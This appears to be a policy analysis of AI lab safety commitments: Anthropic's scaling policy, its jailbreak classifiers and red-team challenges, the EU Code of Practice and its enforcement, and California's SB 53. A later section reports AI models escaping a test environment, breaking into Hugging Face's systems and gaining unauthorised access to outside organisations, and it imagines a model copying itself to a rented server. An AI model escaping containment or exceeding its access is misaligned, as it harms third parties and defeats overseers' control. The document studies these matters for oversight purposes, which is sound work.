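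Anthropic's main defence was Constitutional Classifiers. Its researchers listed prohibited uses, weapons-related uses that could be legitimate, and clearly harmless uses. They had a language model generate example conversations of each kind, then trained other models, the classifiers, to tell the three kinds apart. The classifiers check users' requests and the main model's answers, and block dangerous answers as the model produces them. Anthropic did not try to stop people extracting single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin, or to defend against jailbreaks that work on only a few questions.

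The threshold required Anthropic to have safeguards ready whenever a model became dangerous enough, so the deadline had no fixed date. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below the threshold but had improved on some biological weapons tasks, so the company decided to protect its next frontier model whether or not tests proved that it had to. That model, Claude Opus 4, was released in May 2025, twenty months after the first version of the policy, though building the safeguards may have taken less time.

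Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives evidence that the classifiers worked. The company challenged the public to get a model with an earlier version of the classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four managed all eight. Those four took an estimated 50 hours on average, and each needed at least 33. In an earlier study, 405 invited participants spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak that produced answers nearly as detailed as an unguarded model's.

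Anthropic also scored how much useful detail the successful jailbreaks produced. They averaged 4.8 points across the eight questions, compared with 7.0 for a model with no safeguards. The company concluded that many jailbreaks make a model less capable. The evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Anthropic acknowledges, participants moved on as soon as they reached a passing score. On one question, the jailbreaks scored higher than the model with no safeguards.

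Anthropic put different classifiers from these into service. The new ones were smaller, and the company had tuned them to block fewer harmless requests, so it warned that they might be easier to defeat. They also at first covered only biological weapons, whereas the challenge had been about chemical ones. Tests of the new system found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, for which Anthropic says it had remedies.

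The safeguards refuse some ordinary requests from users and increase the computing the company needs. In a January 2025 paper, Sharma and colleagues reported that a version meant for practical use refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. A year later, Anthropic's researchers described a successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, which refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needed about a fortieth of the computing of the system they compared it with. A lab that only wanted to claim compliance would have had little reason to keep improving the method after May 2025.

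Whether all this met the standard depended on what "robust" meant, and Anthropic had to decide that too. It read the standard as requiring significant obstacles on the most likely routes to a weapon. The company acknowledged that a reader could reasonably expect more, such as protection against unlikely routes, but thought the benefit would not justify the burden. Anthropic interpreted an ambiguous rule and then judged its own compliance, as the employers that Edelman studied had done, but it also published the alternatives it had rejected, which most of those employers did not.

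Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached this level of protection without something very like the policy. Researchers worked on the classifiers largely because of pressure from the policy. But he gives at least as much weight to coordination. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep them cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decided who deserved an exemption, and made sure partner companies selling access to Claude ran the same protections. Many of these people had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous. A public goal backed by the leadership gave the official in charge of the policy a reason to call on all of them.

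This account of a forcing function is believable, but nobody can check what Anthropic would have done without it. The company notes that some competitors have built similar classifiers for biological weapons. They may have followed Anthropic's example, or labs might have built such defences anyway. Karnofsky himself is unsure whether this narrow kind of protection deserved so much of the company's effort.

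He is more confident that writing the safeguards report was useful. He worked on it, and found that collecting information from across the company showed where the defences were weakest and which parts of the argument mattered most. The report also affected later decisions, because when someone proposed an exemption or a change to the classifiers, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the next update. Writing a report can therefore build some capacity, at least when the writers have to argue that particular defences work and expect to update the argument later.

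### Two readings of the security standard

ASL-3 also required Anthropic to be highly protected against most attackers trying to steal its model weights. Karnofsky considers the results mixed. The company built up its security capacity more aggressively and put a lot of work into egress bandwidth controls, which limit how fast data can leave its systems. Because a large model's weights take up so much space, these limits would make a thief take longer to copy them and be easier to catch.

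Karnofsky thinks the controls were a reasonable bet, but worries that concentrating on them left too little effort for ordinary security, the many small improvements that protect against all sorts of attack. He takes some of the blame because he had emphasised the theft of model weights himself.

Staff disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought that even a technically skilled employee with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard did not cover such employees. Karnofsky suspects the company would have met the narrower standard even without the bandwidth controls.

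On 14 May 2025, the month in which it activated ASL-3, Anthropic settled the question by excluding sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covered. Previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It argued that the weapons threat came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than a theft. The argument may be right, but a company that was running out of time would have made the same change as one that found it convincing.

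### Thresholds that were too costly to cross

The next levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5, went badly. Staff generally understood them to require protection against state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much. The company also cited a report from RAND, an American research institute, that describes the highest level of security as "currently not possible".

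According to Karnofsky, the urgency that had driven the ASL-3 work disappeared. An impossible goal gave staff little help in deciding what to work on next. They could gamble on ambitious projects that would probably waste resources, or make gradual improvements and hope that the deadline would not arrive soon.

It also put pressure on the people who assessed risk. If they had concluded that a model had crossed one of these thresholds, Anthropic would have had to slow down or stop while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgements as a result.

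Other documents show how much the policy left to judgement. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, the threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. But it added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, Anthropic removed that threshold in version 3.0 of the policy and left only a higher one for AI research. Karnofsky would regard this as repairing a rule that distorted people's judgement. A critic could say that Anthropic removed a limit just as it was about to reach it, and the dates fit both explanations.

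Anthropic had a similar problem in biology. By early 2026, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, partly because the company had more powerful models by the time such studies ended. Anthropic never reached the clear moment that the policy's designers had expected, when a dangerous result would persuade governments to act.

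### Karnofsky's rule and version 3.0

Karnofsky concludes that a forcing function works best when its goal is ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial, by which he means still worth the effort if circumstances change or a better use for the same people turns up. Anthropic had originally worked backwards from what would make the risk low, without first asking what its staff could do.

| Goal | Within reach? | Result in Karnofsky's account |
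|---|---|---|
| Resist jailbreaks for certain weapons | Yes, with great effort | Strong protection and better coordination |
| ASL-3 security, excluding sophisticated insiders | Yes, fairly easily | The company probably met it without the new controls |
| ASL-3 security, including them | Not in the time available | Confusion about the aim |
| Security against state-backed thieves | Not without a very long delay | Little urgency and pressure on risk assessments |

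Karnofsky derived his rule from these cases, so it naturally fits them, but it is harder to apply in advance. When Anthropic promised to resist jailbreaks in 2023, almost anyone could find a universal jailbreak, and Karnofsky says only that the goal turned out to be achievable. A cautious manager applying his rule that year might have rejected the goal that became his best example. American carmakers also had limits imposed on them before they knew how to comply, and they met some of those limits, though late.

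Version 3.0 divides the old policy into three parts. The first recommends standards for the whole industry to keep catastrophic risk low. For example, before releasing the most dangerous kinds of model, developers should make a strong argument that nobody will be able to use or steal them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet these standards alone. It promises less, mainly to keep or improve its existing ASL-3 protections.

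Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold back until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer has a significant lead. If all its main competitors can make such a case, it will match them. Anthropic concedes that it often won't know enough to tell whether either situation applies.

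The second part is a Risk Report every three to six months, covering public models and the more dangerous internal ones. The company must give its overall judgement of the risk and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. Karnofsky expects these reports to be more honest than the old assessments, because a finding of high risk no longer triggers a pause.

The third part is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated, nonbinding goals. Anthropic (2026) hopes that publishing them will help it coordinate large projects across departments, as the ASL-3 goal did. The company says it will openly grade its progress and try not to weaken goals just because it can't carry them out.

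### Objections and Karnofsky's replies

Karnofsky works for the company he is assessing, and a policy without an implied pause constrains that company less. He admits his own mistakes and judges several projects unfavorably, which makes his account more credible. But outsiders can't test his most important evidence, which is about conversations, motives and pressure inside Anthropic.

Many people were angry that Anthropic had dropped what they took for a promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, makes their case in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He quotes the first version of the policy, which committed Anthropic to "pause the scaling" of its models when it could not meet its own safety procedures. He also quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, who recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. People decided whether to work for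 Anthropic, or how far to trust it, partly on that understanding.

Mowshowitz accepts that an unworkable promise should be dropped, and he credits Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to break its word. But he objects that a promise restrains a company only if breaking it would hurt the company. If Anthropic can replace commitments with aspirations whenever they become inconvenient, he sees little reason to rely on the next set. He also worries that the company will invest less in precautions now that it will not have to stop without them.

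Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, agrees that he and his colleagues had made the commitments sound much firmer than they were, and that this deserves criticism. Karnofsky also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. But he says a pause by one company was never a central aim of such policies, and Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its own. In his experience, the old policy worked because everyone at the company knew leadership had publicly backed a goal. Staff who missed such a goal could still expect embarrassment, annoyed managers and a worse performance review.

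That reply is persuasive for the jailbreak work, which went ahead without anyone stopping a model, but less so for a goal that conflicts with a major release, because a company may be willing to accept the embarrassment.

Williams and Freund object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports. Version 3.0 required outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covered a model above the highest AI research threshold and was heavily redacted. They suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff or amount of money for each Roadmap goal. Nearly every safety framework lacks this kind of direct commitment to capacity. Overall, they came to see the new version fairly favourably, because they had doubted that the company would ever pause and preferred an honest policy to an empty one.

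Karnofsky answers that outside review is a large and untested step. A reviewer would see highly sensitive information and could publish damaging conclusions that the company could not rebut without revealing secrets. Few people with the expertise had no ties to Anthropic's staff. He wanted to run reviews before the policy required them, and the company had begun trials. He also expects outsiders to compare the reports and roadmaps that different labs publish, so that a good one puts pressure on other labs to improve theirs.

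The most awkward problem for an outside regulator is that goals meant to be achievable can end up merely convenient for the company, which benefits from easy goals and knows far more than anyone else about what it can do. Karnofsky admits that a company free to do the right thing is also free to do nothing, and that policies like Anthropic's depend on having employees who take them seriously. He doubts that anyone understands the subject well enough to write rules that would make an indifferent company safe. His approach therefore offers governments the least help with indifferent companies, which are the ones they most need it for.

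### What happened to the Roadmap goals

By 19 October 2026, eight months after version 3.0, Anthropic had marked four of its eight older Roadmap goals as complete and retired one. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the original wording and dates of these five.

| Goal | Target date | Position on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
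| Start experimental security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April; their next stage finished on 30 September |
| Publish policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | Complete by 8 July |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside hunters do | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |
| Investigate attacks automatically | 1 January 2027 | Open |
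| Keep central records of AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Improve security across the company | 1 July 2027 | Open |

Two of the four completed goals, the report and the policy proposals, were to produce documents. The report did lead to a larger project on how long Anthropic keeps customers' data. The company chose not to set a public date for that project, saying its internal processes would provide enough pressure. That argument is odd because Anthropic publishes its Roadmap on the grounds that public goals help.

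The jailbreak goal is the best evidence of capacity. Anthropic already paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, and it aimed to build a method that would match or exceed all of them together. It then compared its automated system with the outsiders' entries on eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 contests and tied in the other. The system took a day or two, while the human competitions had run for weeks or months, and the company can use it again on each new classifier. But Anthropic designed and judged the comparison itself, and by October it had published only a summary.

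The security projects show how flexible the goals are. In May, ten days before one deadline, Anthropic moved it back by four and a half months so that staff could work on the company's ordinary security. Karnofsky thought the company had neglected this area, so the delay may have been a good decision. Staff later went beyond the inventory and cost estimates that the goal required by building working prototypes of highly isolated computer systems, but they did little on physical security, which the goal also mentioned. For the other project, they built a way to check that an answer came from a particular set of model weights. Anthropic counted both goals as broadly achieved.

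In October Anthropic also extended its company-wide security goal to cover its platforms and the physical security of its data centres. It added two policy goals, both for documents. One is a proposal on how governments can support outside evaluators who work inside labs. The other, on the pace of AI development, would be hard to fail, because Anthropic can meet it either by publishing a proposal or by explaining why it decided not to.

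Anthropic has kept revising the policy too, reaching version 3.4 by July 2026. Some changes strengthened oversight. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can now ask for an outside review and must approve the reviewers. Another change reduced the number of employees who see the complete Risk Reports, from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200. Anthropic has redefined the AI research threshold twice because it found dramatic acceleration difficult to define precisely.

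The retired goal is the hardest to judge. It called for regular checks of a sample of Claude's training data against its constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should behave. It also called for thorough attempts to find flaws in the company's arguments that its models are safe. Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after the target date. The company had done much of the work but had tested its safety arguments less extensively than it intended. It stopped running the data checks routinely because they found nothing that its existing reviews had missed.

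It is sensible to drop a useless check, since requiring staff to continue it would produce paperwork. But when a check finds nothing, the data may be clean or the check may be weak. Anthropic could find out which by planting faults in a sample and counting how many the check catches, much as it already tests its methods on models it has deliberately trained to misbehave.

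## The EU Code of Practice: a year to prepare, then enforcement

Any lab that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must follow the EU's AI Act, which Anthropic can't change at will as it can its own policy. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine labs that don't comply.

The Act came into force on 1 August 2024. A general-purpose model is one that can do many different tasks. In practice, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, the Commission looks for a model that can generate language and whose training took more than 10²³ FLOP, or basic arithmetic operations. Article 53 gives the provider of such a model duties that it can mostly meet by writing documents: it must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the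 training data.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, meaning models that could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against hackers. A lab needs people who can test and secure models to meet these duties, but the Act doesn't specify how much testing is enough.

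The Code of Practice spells out the Act's duties in chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers, and a chapter on safety and security for providers of systemic-risk models. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. It can also expect more frequent and more detailed information requests than a signatory, according to the Commission's guidelines as summarised in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026).

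### Twenty-three days' notice, then a year without fines

| Date | Step | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act comes into force | A year before the duties begin |
| 2 May 2025 | Legal deadline for finishing the Code | Would have left 92 days before the duties |
| 10 July 2025 | The experts deliver the final Code | 23 days before the duties, 388 before enforcement |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for new models | A year before enforcement |
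| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties | |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties begin for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 | Two years more than for new models |

The experts finished the code 69 days late, but the EU did not move the start of the duties, so labs lost three-quarters of the notice they should have had. They did have something to work from, because the experts had published three drafts since November 2024 and several labs already had safety frameworks. But the 23 days left were only enough to compare a policy with the final text and sign the code, and far too few to recruit an evaluation team. Any chance the EU's timetable gave labs to build capacity came in the following year.

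During that year the duties applied, but the European Commission could not enforce them. Its AI Office talked with labs about how they assessed and reduced risks, in what the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues". The Commission also planned to rely on a panel of independent scientists, who from August 2025 could alert it to dangerous models, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*. But it appointed the panel's members only in June 2026, so the panel had no members for ten of the twelve months in which the Commission could not fine labs.

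The Commission also needed the year to prepare. The detailed rules on how it evaluates models and conducts cases that could end in a fine came into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after its enforcement powers did, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

By contrast, the EU delayed the same Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets into a university. The rules were due to start applying on 2 August 2026, but they depended on technical standards that weren't ready. In September 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, opposed a delay and pressed the standards bodies to finish, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*. Two months later the Commission proposed a delay. The delay is now law, and *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati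 and Kolt, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

The EU's governments gave the delay final approval on 29 June 2026, 34 days before the original deadline. As with medical devices, the delay benefited companies that had waited. For general-purpose models, the EU kept its deadline even though the instructions were late, and softened the effect with a year without fines. That approach gives labs less reason to expect the next deadline to slip.

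### From framework to model report

A lab that realises the model it is training will pass 10²⁵ FLOP has two weeks to notify the Commission. If it has signed the Code's safety chapter, it must then adopt a safety framework within four weeks. In the framework, the lab must specify when in development staff will run lighter tests, which results would make a risk unacceptable, and who is responsible. It must also estimate when it will build a model in a more dangerous category. A new lab could therefore have to adopt a framework within six weeks of learning that it needs one, long before it could hire the people to carry it out.

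The lab next identifies the risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation, in which a model changes people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. It must also look for others. A lab writing a voluntary framework, by contrast, could leave out a danger it found awkward to test.

The Code requires evaluation methods that are at least state of the art, but it is more exact about working conditions. It indicates that 20 working days is enough for most evaluations, whereas OpenAI reportedly gave some testers a few days in 2025. Labs must normally also use independent outside evaluators, but in November 2026 the AI Office was still publishing workshop findings on what should qualify them (European Commission, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose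 AI models*).

The lab then compares the results with its acceptance criteria. The criteria must include measurable risk tiers, with at least one that the model has not reached. The lab must also allow a safety margin. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it can't release the model until it has reduced that risk. But the lab defines the tiers itself, just as the Seoul signatories chose their own thresholds.

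Finally, the lab sends the AI Office a model report, normally by the day of release. In the report, the lab has to argue that the risk is acceptable and describe what would undermine that argument. It also has to include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

The sample requirement is small but could do a lot of good. A policy team can describe a test it knows little about, but it can't supply random transcripts unless somebody has run the test. An expert reading five transcripts may notice that the model misunderstood the task or refused to try. Five are too few to estimate how often this happened, so the AI Office can ask for more. New York's rules on hiring software specified a number but let auditors calculate it from invented data. The Code's drafters avoided that mistake by specifying much of the evidence exactly, while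 letting the lab choose its thresholds and, for the most part, its methods.

### Measure 8.2 asks for staff and compute

Commitment 8 of the Code is one of the very few demands on AI labs that mention the resources a lab must give its safety staff. Measure 8.1 requires a lab to assign four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk: overseeing the work, owning the risk, supporting and monitoring the risk owners, and providing assurance, as an internal auditor does. Measure 8.2 requires the lab to give the people with these responsibilities appropriate staff, money, information and computing power, and requires its management bodies to oversee this. Measure 8.3 concerns the lab's attitude to risk.

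Measure 8.1 probably requires something new from many labs, since most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored did not cover internal audit. Still, a lab could meet much of it quickly by writing names on a chart. Measure 8.2 comes closer to requiring capacity, because a lab that names a risk owner but provides no staff or computing time clearly falls short of it.

What counts as appropriate is less clear. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, examines how to read these measures. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding law and the purpose of the rule. It also applies two general principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile*, the second of which says lawyers should read a rule so that it has a practical effect. Under *effet utile*, "appropriate" can hardly mean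 whatever the lab was already spending. Proportionality would let a lab with a less dangerous model spend less.

The study gives priorities for all three measures but a detailed checklist only for Measure 8.1, which it identifies as most in need of clarification. A lab's lawyers therefore have more guidance on job titles than on budgets. The guidance also came almost fifteen months after the duties began, when labs had presumably settled on their own interpretations. Edelman found that courts tended to adopt regulated organizations' interpretations of vague laws, and the Commission will have to be careful not to do the same.

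The AI Office is free to ask labs how many people and how much compute they devote to systemic risk. If a lab reported 12 people and 1% of its compute one year, then 30 people and 2% the next, the AI Office would have better evidence of growing capacity than any model card provides. It would still have to check that the lab had not simply given 18 existing employees new titles, and an outsider would struggle to judge whether 30 people and 2% were enough.

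### Who signed and who refused

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. Google signed but warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe and expose trade secrets. Mistral signed after its chief executive had joined other European business leaders in asking for a two-year pause in the rules.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". In May 2026, Christoph still described Meta as the most prominent company outside the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It called other parts of the rules "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and objected to the copyright provisions.

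xAI accepted the chapter that requires the most technical work and rejected the two that mostly require documents and policies. Its choice may have been about legal exposure, since a statement about copyright can be used against a company in court, whereas a safety report goes to a regulator in confidence. The choice is weak evidence that xAI was keen on testing, because the company had a poor record of keeping to its own safety framework that summer. Meta's refusal to sign does not show that it tests less, because the Act binds it whether or not it signs.

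### What labs did with the year

The public record of the grace year consists mostly of documents that describe other documents. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported on 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began, that OpenAI had outlined how its safety, security and transparency work aligned with the Code. Such an outline may help the AI Office navigate a large company, but a lab could publish one whether it had doubled its evaluation team or only put new headings on old policies.

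Lawyers' advice also leaned towards paperwork. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) gave competent advice, most of it work for a legal department. It recommended that providers work out which deadline applied to each model, confirm that their documentation was complete and "internally consistent", and set up procedures for answering official requests. It also told providers of systemic-risk models to review how they evaluated and secured those models.

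Some companies didn't produce the paperwork. The Act requires a public summary of training data, and the Commission supplied a template for it. By August 2026 many labs had given only cursory information or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Older models have until 2027, so some of these gaps were lawful. Others are hard to blame on a lack of time or clarity, because a lab knows roughly what it trained its model on and the template lists what to include. Labs had other reasons to hold back, including copyright lawsuits, and nobody could fine them yet.

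There is some evidence on the other side. The Commission reports that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it, and that its dialogues with them were meant to improve their practices, though it has not published an example of a practice that improved. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, also describes the supervision that year as very cooperative. Cooperation can teach a lab a great deal, especially if it has never had to explain its methods to a sceptical expert, but it can also let the lab put off the expensive parts of implementing the Code.

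It is hard to compare the leading labs before and after the Code, because the drafters based it partly on those labs' existing frameworks. Mistral would be a more informative case, because it signed the Code but was not among the twelve companies whose published frameworks METR counted in December 2025. If Mistral now has a working evaluation team, the Code may be partly responsible.

Outsiders can't easily find out whether labs built new capacity during the grace year, because labs send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office in confidence. The Code requires them to publish summaries only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Confidentiality may lead labs to report bad results more honestly, since competitors and opposing lawyers won't read them. But it also means outsiders must judge the grace year from a small and unrepresentative part of the evidence.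 That part shows more signs of labs matching existing work to the Code than of labs building new capacity, though the confidential reports could change this picture.

### The AI Office's powers and first requests

The Act gives the Commission three main powers over providers of general-purpose models, which Christoph describes as steps of increasing severity. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. Article 93 lets it require a lab to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Stan notes that the Commission can fine a lab for refusing to answer an information request even if the lab has broken no other rule. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, which would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

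Article 93 also lets a lab offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding in return for closing the matter. This could be the most useful of the powers for building capacity, because a binding commitment could specify how many evaluators a particular lab needs, which a general duty to assess risk can't do. If the Commission accepted vague assurances, though, Christoph expects labs would conclude that vague assurances are enough.

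The Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, 22 days after its powers began. Euractiv reported them on 26 August, although some accounts say they were sent on the 29th. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in America, Europe and Asia received requests. Most of the questions to this larger group were about copyright. The Commission particularly wanted answers from developers that had not published their training data summary or had ignored its informal questions.

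The Commission also asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety. Virkkunen told Euractiv that it wanted to know how they stopped people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitored a model's use after release. Some providers did not receive these questions, she said, because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

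A lab could answer the question about access with a list of evaluators, dates and permissions, which the evaluators could confirm. The question about recommendations tests capacity even better, because a lab has to show that somebody read a criticism and had the authority to act on it. By contrast, Mätzler infers from the requests that the AI Office expected providers to have classified their models, drafted their documentation, appointed a representative and either signed the Code or found another way to follow it. A legal department could do all of that except follow the Code.

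The AI Office has to judge the answers with a small team. Agence Europe reported in June 2026 that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The office also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which may help with Measure 8.2, since a lab's employees know whether the team described in its framework exists.

### Escaped models and the gap in incident reporting

The requests followed accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment during an internal evaluation of hacking ability and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern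 mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on Euronews reporting. These requests are the clearest public sign so far that a lab can't satisfy the EU with whatever it chooses to write. Under the White House pledge, nobody was responsible for reading companies' submissions and asking for more.

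It is less certain that the Act covers what happened. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Constantin reports that some lawyers think this puts the labs' internal tests out of reach. If they are right, the Act does not apply when labs run their most dangerous experiments, and containing a model during a test depends on the labs' own promises. But the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, and providers have to manage systemic risk throughout it. The exemption is also a poor defence for a lab that was testing a model it already sold. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the two cases as the first test of these limits.

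OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. The Code sets deadlines for such reports, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for some other harms. But *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but future ones may not be.

That could happen under the Act's definition, which counts an incident as serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Suppose a model gets out of its test environment, reaches the internet and copies itself to a rented server. An engineer finds the copy an hour later and deletes it before it does any damage. The lab would have a good argument that it owed no report. But airlines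 report near misses to learn from them, and safety researchers would likewise learn more from this escape than from many accidents that did cause damage.

The gap also affects what labs build. A lab that must report only harm can wait for a victim to complain instead of building the monitoring it would need to report every escape. But a wider duty would lead engineers to report trivial faults to be safe, and 40 officials would have to read those reports. A narrower addition, such as any case in which a model leaves the environment its developers put it in, would cover the example above but not every software error.

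By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for this information. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, dated 25 November 2026, describes the requests, to which members of the scientific panel had contributed questions. The companies had to account for every instance in which their models breached containment, say whether any had affected the EU, and explain what they had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices.

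These were the strongest steps the Commission had announced by early December 2026, and it had announced no fines or recalls. The question about changes comes closer to measuring capacity than anything in the August requests, because a lab can't answer it by describing a policy it already had. But any changes the labs report will be hard to credit to the Act, because two labs whose models had broken into other organisations already had plenty of reasons to improve their containment before the Commission wrote to them.

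## California's SB 53: holding labs to frameworks they write themselves

The EU's Code of Practice is fairly exact about what a safety framework must contain. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, instead lets a large developer write its own framework more or less as it likes, then legally requires the developer to follow it.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text. The heaviest duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and that had revenue above $500 million the year before. Such a company must:

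- publish a framework on ten topics, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks from models it uses internally, and comply with it
- review the framework every year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification
- publish a report by the time it releases each new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part (a system card can serve as this report)
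- send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule
- tell the same office about critical safety incidents within 15 days.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation.

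A company only has to describe how it "approaches" each of the ten topics, so a lab that rarely uses outside assessors can write that it uses them where it sees a need. The duty to send summaries of "any assessment" is similarly loose, because a lab that does few assessments will have few summaries to send.

SB 53 also forbids companies from retaliating against staff who work on these risks and report a violation to the Attorney General. This may be the law's best protection against empty paperwork, because those employees know whether the tests described in a report took place.

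### Ninety-four days' notice

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, 94 days later. Labs could anticipate the main duties from 9 July 2025, when Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, issued the press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025). But they couldn't be sure the bill would become law, because Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous one.

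The leading labs had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, as the legislators stated in the bill, so the short notice hardly mattered to them. SB 53 could still affect whether they follow those frameworks.

SB 1047, the more ambitious bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, submit to yearly outside audits and be able to shut the models down promptly, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). In his veto message, Newsom agreed that the state needed safety protocols but objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" (quoted in California Assembly, 2025). He convened a working group whose recommendations shaped SB 53.

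A lab that can't shut down its model violates SB 53 only if it promised that it could, whereas SB 1047 would have required this ability whatever the lab's framework contained.

### Why a vague promise is safer

Suppose one lab promises in its framework that before each release, 40 novices will attempt a set of biology tasks with and without the model's help. Another promises to "consider" such trials "where appropriate". Both are in a hurry to release their next model, so the first lab recruits only 30 novices and the second runs no trial. The first lab has done far more testing, but it is the only one that has clearly broken its framework.

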